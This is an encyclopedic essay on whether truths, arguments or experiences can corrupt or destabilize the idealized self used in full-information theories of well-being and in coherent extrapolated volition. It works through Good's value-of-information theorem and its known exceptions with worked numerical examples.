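# Corrupting and destabilizing information in the extrapolation of a person's values

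## What is extrapolating a person's values, and what is information supposed to do in it?

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned longer and understood themselves better. The answer is called the person's extrapolated volition, and the imagined, improved person who gives it is called the idealized self. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain what makes something good for someone. More recently it has become a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do on people's behalf. People often want the wrong thing because they have a fact wrong, so both uses rely heavily on information. But some truths, arguments or experiences might damage the reasoning they are supposed to improve, and keeping them out might produce an answer the person has no reason to accept.

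In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him. He would be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently, and he would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was. In this easy case, Yudkowsky's phrase "knew more" means correcting one of Fred's beliefs, leaving the rest of him unchanged, and asking him again.

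Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is how to program an AI. Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize the man he would become. He calls the gap between the two "distance". It is short when the person would readily agree with the result once somebody explained it, and long when he would find it incomprehensible. In the box example, the new fact changes only Fred's view of how to get the diamond, not his desire for it. An education can also change what he cares about, and the phrase "knew more" covers both cases.

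He proposes that a superintelligent machine start from the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, which is what people would wish under four conditions. They would know more, with true beliefs replacing false ones and filling gaps. They would think faster, which also covers thinking better, so someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would get the simpler plan that another week's thought would have produced. They would be more the people they wished they were, so Fred's urge to kill a man he hates would not count if Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. And they would have grown up farther together, so the machine models them as changing in one another's company. "Coherent" means that the machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

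"Information" is a broad term here. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes extrapolating an individual in the direction of true knowledge, the consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge and self-control. In one of its examples, a person wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, but drops the campaign after seeing how much bitterness lies behind it. Yudkowsky would also add experience. He imagines inserting knowledge into a mind, letting it think for a year, and watching its opinions after fifty years of growing up. Since the knowledge has to be true, any trouble has to come from truths, arguments, or experiences rather than from lies.

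### From desire to advice

The philosophical version begins with Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick argues that a person's good cannot simply be whatever they desire, because they may find it worthless once they have it. They would need a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. Never regretting the choice is not enough either, because some conduct changes people's desires so that they come to prefer a lesser good to a greater one and live out their days as a "contented pig". Sidgwick therefore defines a person's good on the whole as what they would desire now, before any such change, if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to them.

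This deals with corruption by living a life, but not obviously with corruption by imagining one, since a forecast vivid enough to inform a person's desires may also alter them.

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, applies Sidgwick's notion to whole plans of life. On his account, the plan a person would adopt with full information determines that person's real good. Rawls counts facts about the origin of a desire as useful information, for instance that the desire is an overreaction to earlier deprivation. In this part of his theory, knowing the facts has value only because it helps people carry out rational plans, and he allows that some mistaken opinions may be "useful illusions". Richard Brandt, to whom Rawls acknowledges a debt, turned the idea into something closer to a treatment, in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with the relevant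 facts.

All these formulas are flawed because what a fully informed self wants for itself may differ from what is good for the actual person. On the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and so has good reason to look up the session times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up. If a person's good were whatever their informed self wanted for itself, looking up the times would do the actual person no good, which is absurd. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a more serious example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered that it enjoys proving theorems. That self's desire to work on hard problems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

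Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by asking a different question. He imagines that an actual person, A, has an idealized counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. Railton asks what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were to find himself in A's place. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear liquids he needs, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Theories that define a person's good as what their idealized self would want the actual person to want are called ideal advisor theories.

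Asking the informed self for advice accounts for the difference in circumstances between the two selves, but it does much less to address a difference in values. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and who then wants his actual self to convert too. He also points out that an informed self might want a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his counterpart, and nobody would conclude from this that hard work was good for the counterpart. The advisor needs some standard for giving advice. Shemmer argues that this standard can't be benevolence, because benevolence means promoting the person's well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

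Railton notes a related problem in a footnote. Giving someone the information and abilities of A+ "may perturb his psychology", much as an instrument can disturb the thing it measures. He does not think this is enough reason to be sceptical about people's interests, since merely asking people to reflect on their preferences also tends to shift them. But he says it calls for a "perturbation theory". Much of the debate about harmful information is about what such a theory could contain.

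### What an error would mean

How serious the perturbation is depends on whether the idealized self's verdict makes something good for the person (the constitutive reading) or is only evidence that it is good for them (the evidential reading). *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a post on a philosophy weblog, raises this issue for Railton's theory by adapting the question Socrates asks about piety and the gods in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something in my interest because my idealized self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interest? David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, draws the same distinction between desires that ground a person's good and desires that merely track it.

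Some authors do not fit neatly into either view. Railton says that the facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not Lonnie-Plus's wants, make clear liquids good for him, which sounds evidential. Yet he picks out the relevant facts as the ones Lonnie-Plus would rely on in forming those wants. The AI proposal is mixed as well. Muehlhauser and crazy88 regard extrapolating an individual as a technique for finding out what that individual values, which only needs to be reasonably accurate, whereas a definition of value has to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky likewise denies that the output for humankind has any moral authority. But Arbital pairs the proposal with a constitutive theory, on which to ask what is right is to ask what an idealized version of the speaker would want.

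Sobel's article replies to the philosopher David Enoch, who uses the analogy of a watch to show why the distinction matters. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong, and we would not have this reason to charge it. Enoch concludes that people who hold the constitutive reading have no good motive for idealizing desires, unless they are openly revising the ordinary notion of value.

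Suppose that an idealized self learns something that plunges them into despair, and they advise the actual person to want nothing. On the evidential reading, the despair has made the idealized self an unreliable guide to the person's good, so the sensible response is to distrust the verdict and look for a better guide. On the constitutive reading, there is no independent good against which to check the verdict. A defender of this reading can still object that somebody ran the procedure wrongly, for example by feeding in a falsehood. But if the procedure ran as specified, the verdict settles what is good for the person, unless the specification was itself mistaken. The defender has to show that mistake without appealing to how bad the verdict looks, because that would bring back the independent standard that the theory did away with.

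Sobel thinks the purpose of the information provides a suitable reason. The information is meant to give the idealized self an accurate understanding of what each option would really be like, and this purpose can guide the design without anyone already knowing the answer. He compares it to finding out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester cleanses the palate between flavours and varies the order, and can do this without knowing which flavour the person will prefer. By the same reasoning, a constitutive theorist could exclude an experience that distorts how the person responds to everything after it. This seems right, but it helps less with values than with ice cream, because people broadly agree on what interferes with tasting but often disagree about what interferes with caring about the right things.

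### Three harms, and two kinds of harmful information

The simplest objection to full information is that some truths are cruel. As stated, this objection doesn't distinguish between truths that would distress the actual person, truths that would damage the imagined deliberation, and truths that would lead to a wrong verdict.

Whether information would distress the actual person is mostly irrelevant, because nobody has to tell them what their idealized self has learned. Lonnie can get his clear liquids without hearing about his kidneys. Yudkowsky goes further and guesses that a machine that displayed its internal reasoning to humanity would hurt people, so he wants one that will "shut up and help". A person's inability to bear knowing something is therefore not, by itself, a reason to keep it from their idealized self. It becomes a reason if the idealized self could not bear it either and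 its verdict would be worse as a result.

Damage to an advisor's deliberation does not always lead to a wrong verdict. A grief-stricken advisor may still see that the liquid in the glass is bleach and not water. And an advisor whose mind works well may still give terrible advice because they acquired new values through a bad process.

Pain counts directly in one case. If a machine has to model the idealized self in such detail that the model can suffer, then the despair is real, whether or not the verdict is right. Yudkowsky proposes forbidding sentient simulations, though he worries that the ban might bias the extrapolation or stop it from getting started. Muehlhauser and crazy88 raise a similar concern about their own suggestion, which involves simulating many versions of one person and letting them vote. The objection applies only to this way of computing the answer, since a philosopher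 who merely imagines Lonnie-Plus hurts no one.

The remaining information threatens the verdict, and it comes in two kinds. Corrupting information is a truth, argument or experience that changes a person's values in a way they have reason not to count as learning. For example, a hospital volunteer discovers that half the other volunteers skip their shifts and that nobody notices. Within a few months she skips hers too, and after a while she no longer cares much about the patients. What she found out was true, but it had no bearing on whether the patients needed company. Information isn't corrupting just because the person dislikes the values it would lead them to. Someone bent on revenge might hate the thought of being talked out of it, but a long conversation about what revenge does to societies is still a fair example of learning.

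Destabilizing information impairs a person's capacity to deliberate or to care, without giving them better values. For example, a father comparing schools for his daughter learns the result of his biopsy. The result is true and even relevant, since it affects how long he will be there to drive her to school, but for the rest of the week he cannot compare anything. His values have not changed, but he temporarily cannot use them. An idealized self that learned every such fact at once might not recover that ability.

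Whoever specifies the idealization must choose between full information and a filter, and both raise problems. Full information is the condition that the idealized self knows every fact relevant to the choice, often vividly. This includes any such facts that would corrupt or destabilize that self, so the verdict may come from someone the information has already corrupted or destabilized. A filter is any rule that decides what the idealized self encounters. But the reason for listening to the Fred who knows about box B was that he knew something the actual Fred does not. A Fred who has been shielded from certain facts lacks that advantage where those facts matter. The actual Fred may also fairly ask who did the shielding and by what right, and the answer threatens to be circular if it is his own idealized self.

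Some filters are mild. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's article against full information theories, suggests letting "full information" mean only what the person is capable of knowing. Yudkowsky expects the extrapolation to leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. On the evidential reading, such a filter needs no more defence than shading a thermometer from the sun, provided there is an independent way to tell that the readings have improved. Such a check is hard to find for values. On the constitutive reading, changing the filter can change what is good for the person, so two equally well-justified filters could give different answers about what is good for the same person.

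## Why does decision theory say that free information cannot hurt?

Decision theory gives a general argument against filters of any kind. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" that a rational person can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. An idealized self reasons without mistakes and gets all its information for free, so the proof seems to fit it even better than ordinary people.

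Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win, given only that the champion jockey is riding him, is correct, and so is the probability given many further facts about the race. Ayer found nothing in the view that explained why a bettor should prefer the second probability. Good's practical answer was that a bettor who uses more of the evidence can expect to gain at least as much, and often more.

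### The theorem and its proof

A street trader must decide tonight what to sell tomorrow. Umbrellas (act A) will bring in 100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Newspapers (act B) will bring in 50 in any weather. She puts the probability of rain at 0.4. Decision theorists give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and here the takings can serve as utilities. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For umbrellas that is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40, and for newspapers it is 50. If she has to choose now, she should choose newspapers, and the choice is worth 50.

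Now suppose she can first hear a forecast that is never wrong. With probability 0.4 she will hear that rain is coming, stock umbrellas and earn 100. With probability 0.6 she will hear that the day will be dry, stock newspapers and earn 50. Choosing after the forecast is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing, which is 20 here.

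Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the trader also needs a rule for updating her probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines the conditional probability of one statement given another as the probability of both divided by the probability of the second. Someone who updates by conditionalization adopts this as her new probability for the first statement when she learns that the second is true. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it will rain. The trader will hear a forecast of rain with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Her probability of rain then rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, so umbrellas are worth about 73. After a dry forecast (probability 0.56), her probability of rain falls to about 0.14, and she stays with newspapers. Choosing after this forecast is worth 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 50 = 60.

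She may still be unlucky. On about 12 days in 100, she will hear a forecast of rain, the day will stay dry, and she will get nothing instead of 50. But on about 32 days in 100, she will get 100 instead of 50. Good's theorem concerns what she can expect before she hears the forecast and doesn't guarantee the result on any single day.

For the general case, write EU(a) for the expected utility of act a on the person's present probabilities, P(e) for the probability that an observation will have result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of a after updating on e. The theorem is:

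Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

The left side is the value of looking first and taking whichever act is then best. The right side is the value of taking the best act now. The left side is at least as large because the expectation of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the expectations.

To prove this, let b be any act. Whatever the result e, the best act given e is at least as good as b given e, so maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e). Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over all possible results gives the value of looking first on the left and Σₑ P(e) · EU(b | e) on the right. The right side equals EU(b), because the updated expectations for a single act average out to the original one. (For umbrellas, 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 14.3 gives the original 40.) Since b could be any act, including the one that is best now, looking first is worth at least as much as choosing the best act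 now.

Neth states in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the inequality is strict unless one act is best whatever the result. If a forecast is right only 55% of the time, the trader's probability of rain would be about 0.45 even after the forecast predicted rain. She would sell newspapers regardless, so the forecast is worth nothing to her. It has value only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

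In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gives a less formal argument for the same conclusion. A person "is free to ignore the observation", so looking first adds new policies, such as "umbrellas if they forecast rain, otherwise newspapers", without removing any old ones. In Savage's example, a shopper can buy up to three pounds of grapes of unknown quality. Buying at once is worth 1 unit of utility, buying after tasting a few is worth about 1.26, and buying with certain knowledge of the quality is worth 2. If the grocer charges for the taste, the shopper should therefore be willing to give up as much as about 0.26 units of utility for it.

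Savage proved a version of the theorem thirteen years before Good, and Frank Ramsey had derived an analogous result in the 1920s. Ramsey's derivation was in two manuscript pages, "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in his papers at Cambridge in 1986. Torsell also cites the logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 published a related argument about a long series of bets. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of coins in which the red ones land heads 80% of the time and the blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees each coin's colour before betting can change bets to suit it, and so can expect to do at least as well as one who knows only the average for the bag.

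### The assumptions

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Neth both set out what the proof requires. With one addition for dealings with other people, the conditions are these:

- Looking costs nothing. Any money, time or effort that the person spends on it would have to come off the left side of the inequality.
- The person updates correctly. Good also needs her to be certain in advance that she will, because the left side is her own forecast of how she will respond to each result.
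- Her utilities stay fixed throughout. The same numbers score the outcomes before and after she learns.
- Her utility depends on what happens and not on what she believes. A forecast of rain that ruined her evening would break this condition.
- Looking leaves the states of the world alone. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
- No one else reacts. If rival traders see her listening to the forecast and cut their prices, the takings in the example are no longer the right ones.
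- She makes the later choice by the same standard, picking the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms's exception is a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act.

Defenders of the theorem can treat some of these conditions as cases of the first. According to the philosopher Wheeler, it is part of Bayesian lore that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning. Savage argues this way about a patient who would rather not know that his illness is fatal, counting the patient's lost peace of mind as a cost of the information. He concedes that this reading "may seem forced", and refers back to a passage in which he warns that enough reinterpretation of this kind could make the theory true by definition. The argument is not available when information changes a person's values, because the cost has to be measured in utilities, and the utilities themselves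 have changed.

In another respect, the theorem is more general than the trader's example suggests. Good counted consulting evidence one already has as an observation, so the proof also covers reviewing what one knows. Skyrms goes further and drops the requirement that the person learn a definite proposition. The person might simply think about a subject and have an insight. But she must trust the coming change of mind in a specific sense. If she supposes that she will end up with a probability of 0.7 for some statement, her probability for it now, under that supposition, must also be 0.7. A man who knows that five pints of beer will leave him sure he can drive home safely does not meet this condition, because he gives that future certainty no weight today. Skyrms describes the condition as the person's belief that the change will be a legitimate way of acquiring information. Under this condition,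 the theorem covers arguments and reflection as well as facts, which an extrapolation needs.

### From choosing acts to finding values

Savage also shows that choosing after a fuller observation is worth at least as much as choosing after one that contains only part of the same information. A filter removes part of the information, so it can never raise expected utility for an idealized self that meets all the conditions. It lowers expected utility whenever the missing facts would have changed the choice in a way that mattered.

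This result applies directly to mistakes about means. Fred wants the diamond both before and after he learns which box it is in, and learning this does not move the diamond. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats extrapolated volition this way, as the choice a buyer would make if she knew what a better-informed seller or AI system knows. In its example, a buyer chooses between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. If she learns only that raw legumes are toxic, she will eat rice. If she also learns that rice is unhealthy and that boiling removes the toxins, she will eat boiled legumes, the best of the three. The example takes her utility function as given, including whether she cares about health, and information changes only her view of which meal serves it.

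Extrapolation is also supposed to work out what the person's utilities should be, and the theorem helps much less with that. Suppose a woman reads for a year before deciding whether to take over her parents' dairy farm. Learning about soil and debt improves her estimate of what farming would bring her, but learning about cattle may leave her no longer wanting it. If she turns the farm down for that reason, the year of reading may be a loss by her old utilities. It may be a gain by her new ones, but the same might be true if the books had come from a cult. Good's inequality has the same utilities on both sides, so it does not apply to either comparison. Somebody would first have to decide which utilities to use, which is the question the extrapolation was meant to answer.

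One reply is to treat her true values as one more unknown fact, like the weather, as the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot did in the 1970s when they modelled uncertainty about values. If the states of the world include the various things that might really be good for her, a single utility function can cover all of them and Good's proof applies. This suits the evidential reading, on which the idealized self has something to find out. But the woman must already regard the change that the books will make in her as evidence about her good, and the theorem cannot establish whether it is. This requirement is Skyrms's condition again, and corrupting information does not meet it.

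On the constitutive reading, the unknown fact is whatever a specified idealization would lead her to want. The theorem can give her a reason to find out what that is, but it cannot help anyone decide which books belong in the idealization, because a different choice of books could change the fact she is trying to discover.

Theorems like Good's assume settled values, as London and Mohseni (2025) observe in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They prove a counterpart for people who are still working out their values, which is closer to what extrapolation needs. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first the arborist sees two options, dividing the orange or fighting for all of it and perhaps getting none. On reflection she notices that dividing it could mean taking the seeds, which she wants for growing more trees, or the rind, which she has little use for.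 Suppose she had valued "dividing the orange" at 50 because she thought it equally likely to mean something worth 80 or something worth 20. Once she distinguishes the two, she can aim for the one worth 80. The proof again rests on the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least their average, and the expected gain is strictly positive as long as she thinks the two versions might differ in value.

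But London and Mohseni restrict the result to commitments that the person already endorses and is making more precise, and they exclude experiences that transform what someone wants. The theorem covers the arborist's discovery of which part of the orange she had wanted all along, but it would not cover a conversation that left her indifferent to trees. They also require that she value an option now exactly as much as she expects to value it after reflection, so she cannot foresee a drift in either direction. That excludes many of the cases that make people suspicious of information, such as a hospital volunteer who can predict that she will care less about the patients once she knows how many of her colleagues skip their shifts.

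Good's argument applies to people deciding whether to learn something themselves. Neth notes that it does not carry over to deciding whether somebody else should learn it, a point he credits to a later paper by Good. The proof uses the same probabilities to predict the evidence and to judge the choices that follow from it, but two people may disagree about either. Whoever specifies an extrapolation is deciding for somebody else in this way, because they choose what another mind will learn before it gives its verdict.

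## When can more information leave a reasoner worse off?

Good's theorem has many exceptions, and economists and philosophers have found most of them by dropping its assumptions one at a time. In each exception, a sensible person can have reason to turn down free, true information. Many of these exceptions depend on weaknesses that an idealized self lacks by definition, such as a habit of misreading evidence. Only the remaining exceptions matter for extrapolation.

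### Other people react

Ann's field yields a crop worth 100 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one. The reverse is true of Ben's field, and the two kinds of summer are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the money they receive, so the first 50 matters more to them than the second. If each relies on their own field, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. If they agree to pool the crops and split the proceeds, each gets 50 in either kind of summer, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

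Now suppose that a reliable forecaster announces the weather before Ann and Ben have signed anything. Ann has no reason to share if the summer will be wet, and Ben has none if it will be dry. One of them will get 100 and the other nothing, so before the announcement each has an expected utility of only 5. Each would give up as much as half of the guaranteed 50 to prevent the announcement, since the remaining 25 also gives a utility of √25 = 5.

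Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described this effect for whole markets. He concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future until they had finished trading. He also worked through an example with identical people, who each have 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 (with probability 0.6) or 80 next year. Someone who secretly learns which it will be can sell his uninformed neighbours his claims to corn in the case that will not arise, which raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust, nobody has a reason to trade, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

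The announcement harms Ann and Ben only if it comes before they sign. The harm would be smaller if they could still decide what to plant, because knowing the weather would then help them choose. Savage's argument that a person is always free to ignore an observation does not cover this case. Ann cannot make Ben ignore the forecast, so she loses an option even if she ignores it herself.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways in which true information can cause harm. Many involve an enemy or a competitor, but others require no ill will. He calls cases like Ann and Ben's, in which an arrangement works only while people share their ignorance, "unveiling hazards". Insurance is the standard example. He suggests that rich people's support for a social safety net might also weaken if they knew for certain that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it.

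In another of Bostrom's examples, hundreds of fans driving to a music festival reach a junction with vandalized signs. Each driver dimly remembers the way, and each memory has a two in three chance of being correct. The first two drivers happen to turn right. The third remembers that the way is left, but turns right because he reasons that two drivers are less likely to be wrong than he is. Everyone behind him does the same. Bostrom puts the chance that they all get lost at one in nine, in which case the organizers cancel the festival. In thick fog, no driver could see the car in front, so about two thirds would arrive and the festival would almost certainly go ahead. No driver has made a mistake, but the group does worse in clear weather because the later drivers' memories don't affect which way anyone turns.

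### One's later self reacts

A person's own later self can cause the same trouble as Ben. Suppose a woman who is trying to quit smoking can read a free leaflet tonight about the harm she would suffer from smoking tomorrow. Smoking would give her a pleasure worth 10 tomorrow. The harm would come years later, and she thinks it equally likely to be 16 or 36. Tonight, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future and she gives them equal weight, so she hopes not to smoke in either case. Tomorrow, with a cigarette in reach, she will give the later harm only half as much weight.

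If she hasn't read the leaflet, the harm she expects is 26. It will feel like 13, which is more than 10, and she won't smoke. If she has read that the harm is 36, it will feel like 18 and she still won't smoke. But if she has read that the harm is 16, it will feel like 8 and she will smoke, which is a net loss of 6 as she sees things tonight. Reading the leaflet therefore leaves her 3 worse off on average.

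Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analysed a person of this kind who can keep learning about the harm, without expense or effort, for as long as she likes. They found that she may deliberately stop before she knows everything, and that when she does, the outcome is better for her successive selves than if she had learned it all. Their result requires that she be unable to commit herself in advance. If the woman could throw away her cigarettes tonight and had no way to get more, the leaflet would do her no harm.

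Bostrom describes a simpler way for information to weaken someone's resolve. A recovering alcoholic has been resisting wine by not thinking about it, and reading a vivid description of a fine wine makes him think about it, even if he learns nothing about the consequences of drinking.

### Beliefs can be pleasant or painful

In Good's proof, utility depends only on what happens to people, not on how they feel while they wait for it. In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy let a person's utility also depend on states such as anxiety and suspense, which depend on what the person believes about the future.

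Suppose a student has taken an exam and thinks she is equally likely to have passed or failed. The result is in an envelope on her desk, and nothing she does tonight can change it. The quality of her evening is 10√p, where p is the probability she assigns to having passed. If she leaves the envelope closed, the evening is worth about 7.07. If she opens it, the evening will be worth either 10 or 0, which averages 5. The arithmetic is the same as for Ann and Ben, although nobody else is involved.

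Her reason to leave the envelope closed depends on how the quality of her evening varies with p. With 10√p, even a modest chance of having passed gives her most of the enjoyment she would get from knowing she had. If the formula were 10p², even modest doubt would take away much of that enjoyment, so waiting would be worth 2.5, while opening the envelope would still be worth 5. If it were 10p, both would be worth 5. The possibility of bad news is therefore not enough to make ignorance better, because a person who doesn't look still has to live with that possibility.

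Bostrom's example is a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a distant war. If a letter with the news reaches her in time, she will spend her last days in despair; otherwise she will die in peace. Bostrom claims only that the letter would distress her, which doesn't settle whether it would be bad for her on the whole. On some theories of well-being, being ignorant about the things that matter most to a person makes their life worse, even if they never suffer for it. He also allows that knowing something could make a life worse without causing any pain, for example if someone values innocence for its own sake or prefers not to know certain things about their parents.

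### Caution about risk and vague probabilities

The theorem also assumes that people judge an act by its expected utility, and some philosophers think a rational person may do otherwise. Lara Buchak's theory covers people who give extra weight to the worst that could happen. One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak allows the person to shrink these probabilities before multiplying. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, mostly use the example of someone who squares them, so an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of a quarter.

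The case for such theories comes largely from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1,000 for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,000, an 89% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, however much or little they value the extra money. A person can have both if she weights each successive $1,000 by the square of her chance of getting it. To her, the certain $1,000 is worth 1,000 and the lottery about 990, while the 10% chance of $2,000 is worth 20 and the 11% chance of $1,000 about 12.

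This kind of caution can make a free forecast unwelcome to the street trader, who must choose between a sure 50 from newspapers and a gamble on umbrellas. Suppose she squares probabilities and the forecast is right 80% of the time. If it predicts rain, the square of her new probability of rain is about 0.53, so umbrellas will be worth 53 to her and she will switch to them. Before she hears the forecast, she therefore expects to get nothing on 12 days in 100, 50 on 56 days and 100 on 32 days. Her chance of getting at least 50 is 0.88 and of getting 100 is 0.32, so listening is worth 0.88² × 50 + 0.32² × 50, or about 44. Selling newspapers without listening is worth 50, so she should turn the forecast down, and would even pay up to about 6 to avoid hearing it.

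In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes such cases to the risk that evidence will mislead. The trader would have earned 50 on those 12 days if she had not heard the forecast. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the gains from looking always make up for this risk, but for a more cautious person they may not.

A critic can reply that listening to the forecast can't hurt the trader, because she could plan to sell newspapers whatever it predicts, which is worth 50. This holds only if she would stick to the plan after hearing a forecast of rain, when umbrellas would look better to her. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that the theorem holds on a theory where people keep to their plans, though "somewhat trivially". Buchak suggests that a person might have practical grounds for avoiding evidence and still be required to look at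 it for the sake of accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if caution is rational, it should also apply to the pursuit of accuracy. They show that a cautious person can then do better by avoiding evidence even when accuracy is all she cares about. They leave open whether this makes avoiding evidence reasonable or counts against the caution.

A related exception arises for people who have no exact probabilities. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the colours are divided, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value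 of 1 and is worth taking.

The person can first learn, for free, which urn the coin has picked. But that urn might hold only black marbles, only white ones or any mixture, and she has no basis for choosing among these. Whichever urn it is, her probability for black widens from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value widens to the range from −1 to 3. If her rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, she will now refuse the bet and get 0. She can foresee this, so she will pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

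Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published examples of this sort in 2008. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern recommend ignoring the information in some such situations, even if it is relevant to the prediction. Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how paying to stay ignorant could be worthwhile, and they blame the decision rule rather than the vague probabilities. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option beats it. They prove that this rule never requires a person to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows her to.

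### Misread evidence

The people discussed so far all understood what they learned. In *Game Theory without Partitions* (1989), the economist John Geanakoplos studied people who take in every fact they receive but don't notice which facts they have not received. Suppose a woman is considering buying a house that she knows is either sound, has a bad roof, or has bad pipes, and she thinks these are equally likely. Buying it is worth 3 to her if it is sound and −2 if it has either fault. Without further information, buying is worth (3 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, on average. Not buying is worth 0, so she should not buy.

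A roofer will send the buyer a certificate if the roof is good, and a plumber will send one if the pipes are good. If the roof is bad, only the plumber's certificate arrives. She correctly concludes that the pipes are good, but doesn't ask why the roofer has sent nothing. She now thinks the house is equally likely to be sound or to have a bad roof. On that estimate, buying has an expected value of 0.5, so she buys. If the pipes are bad, only the roofer's certificate arrives, and she makes the same mistake about the plumber. If the house is sound, both certificates arrive and she rightly buys it. She buys the house in every case and loses 0.33 on average, although everything she has read is true.

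A person may also refuse information because she expects to misread it. Neth argues that someone unsure that she will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. The trader, for example, might get the infallible forecast backwards. She would then sell newspapers in the rain and umbrellas in the dry, which is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. If the chance of this is above 40%, she should turn the forecast down.

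Irrelevant facts can also mislead. Bostrom cites an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin before they estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, though they could all see that the wheel was irrelevant. He also warns that knowing about biases can worsen some people's judgement by giving them clever ways to dismiss objections.

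### Which exceptions affect an idealized self?

An idealized self makes no mistakes in reasoning, so it would not anchor on a wheel of fortune or overlook a missing certificate. But this protection depends on what it knows about its situation. If somebody has installed a filter without telling it, then like the buyer of the house, it will take the absence of a fact as a sign that there is no such fact. If it knows that the filter is there and how it works, it can often work out from a gap what must be missing. A filter meant to spare an excellent reasoner a particular truth may therefore have to deceive that reasoner as well.

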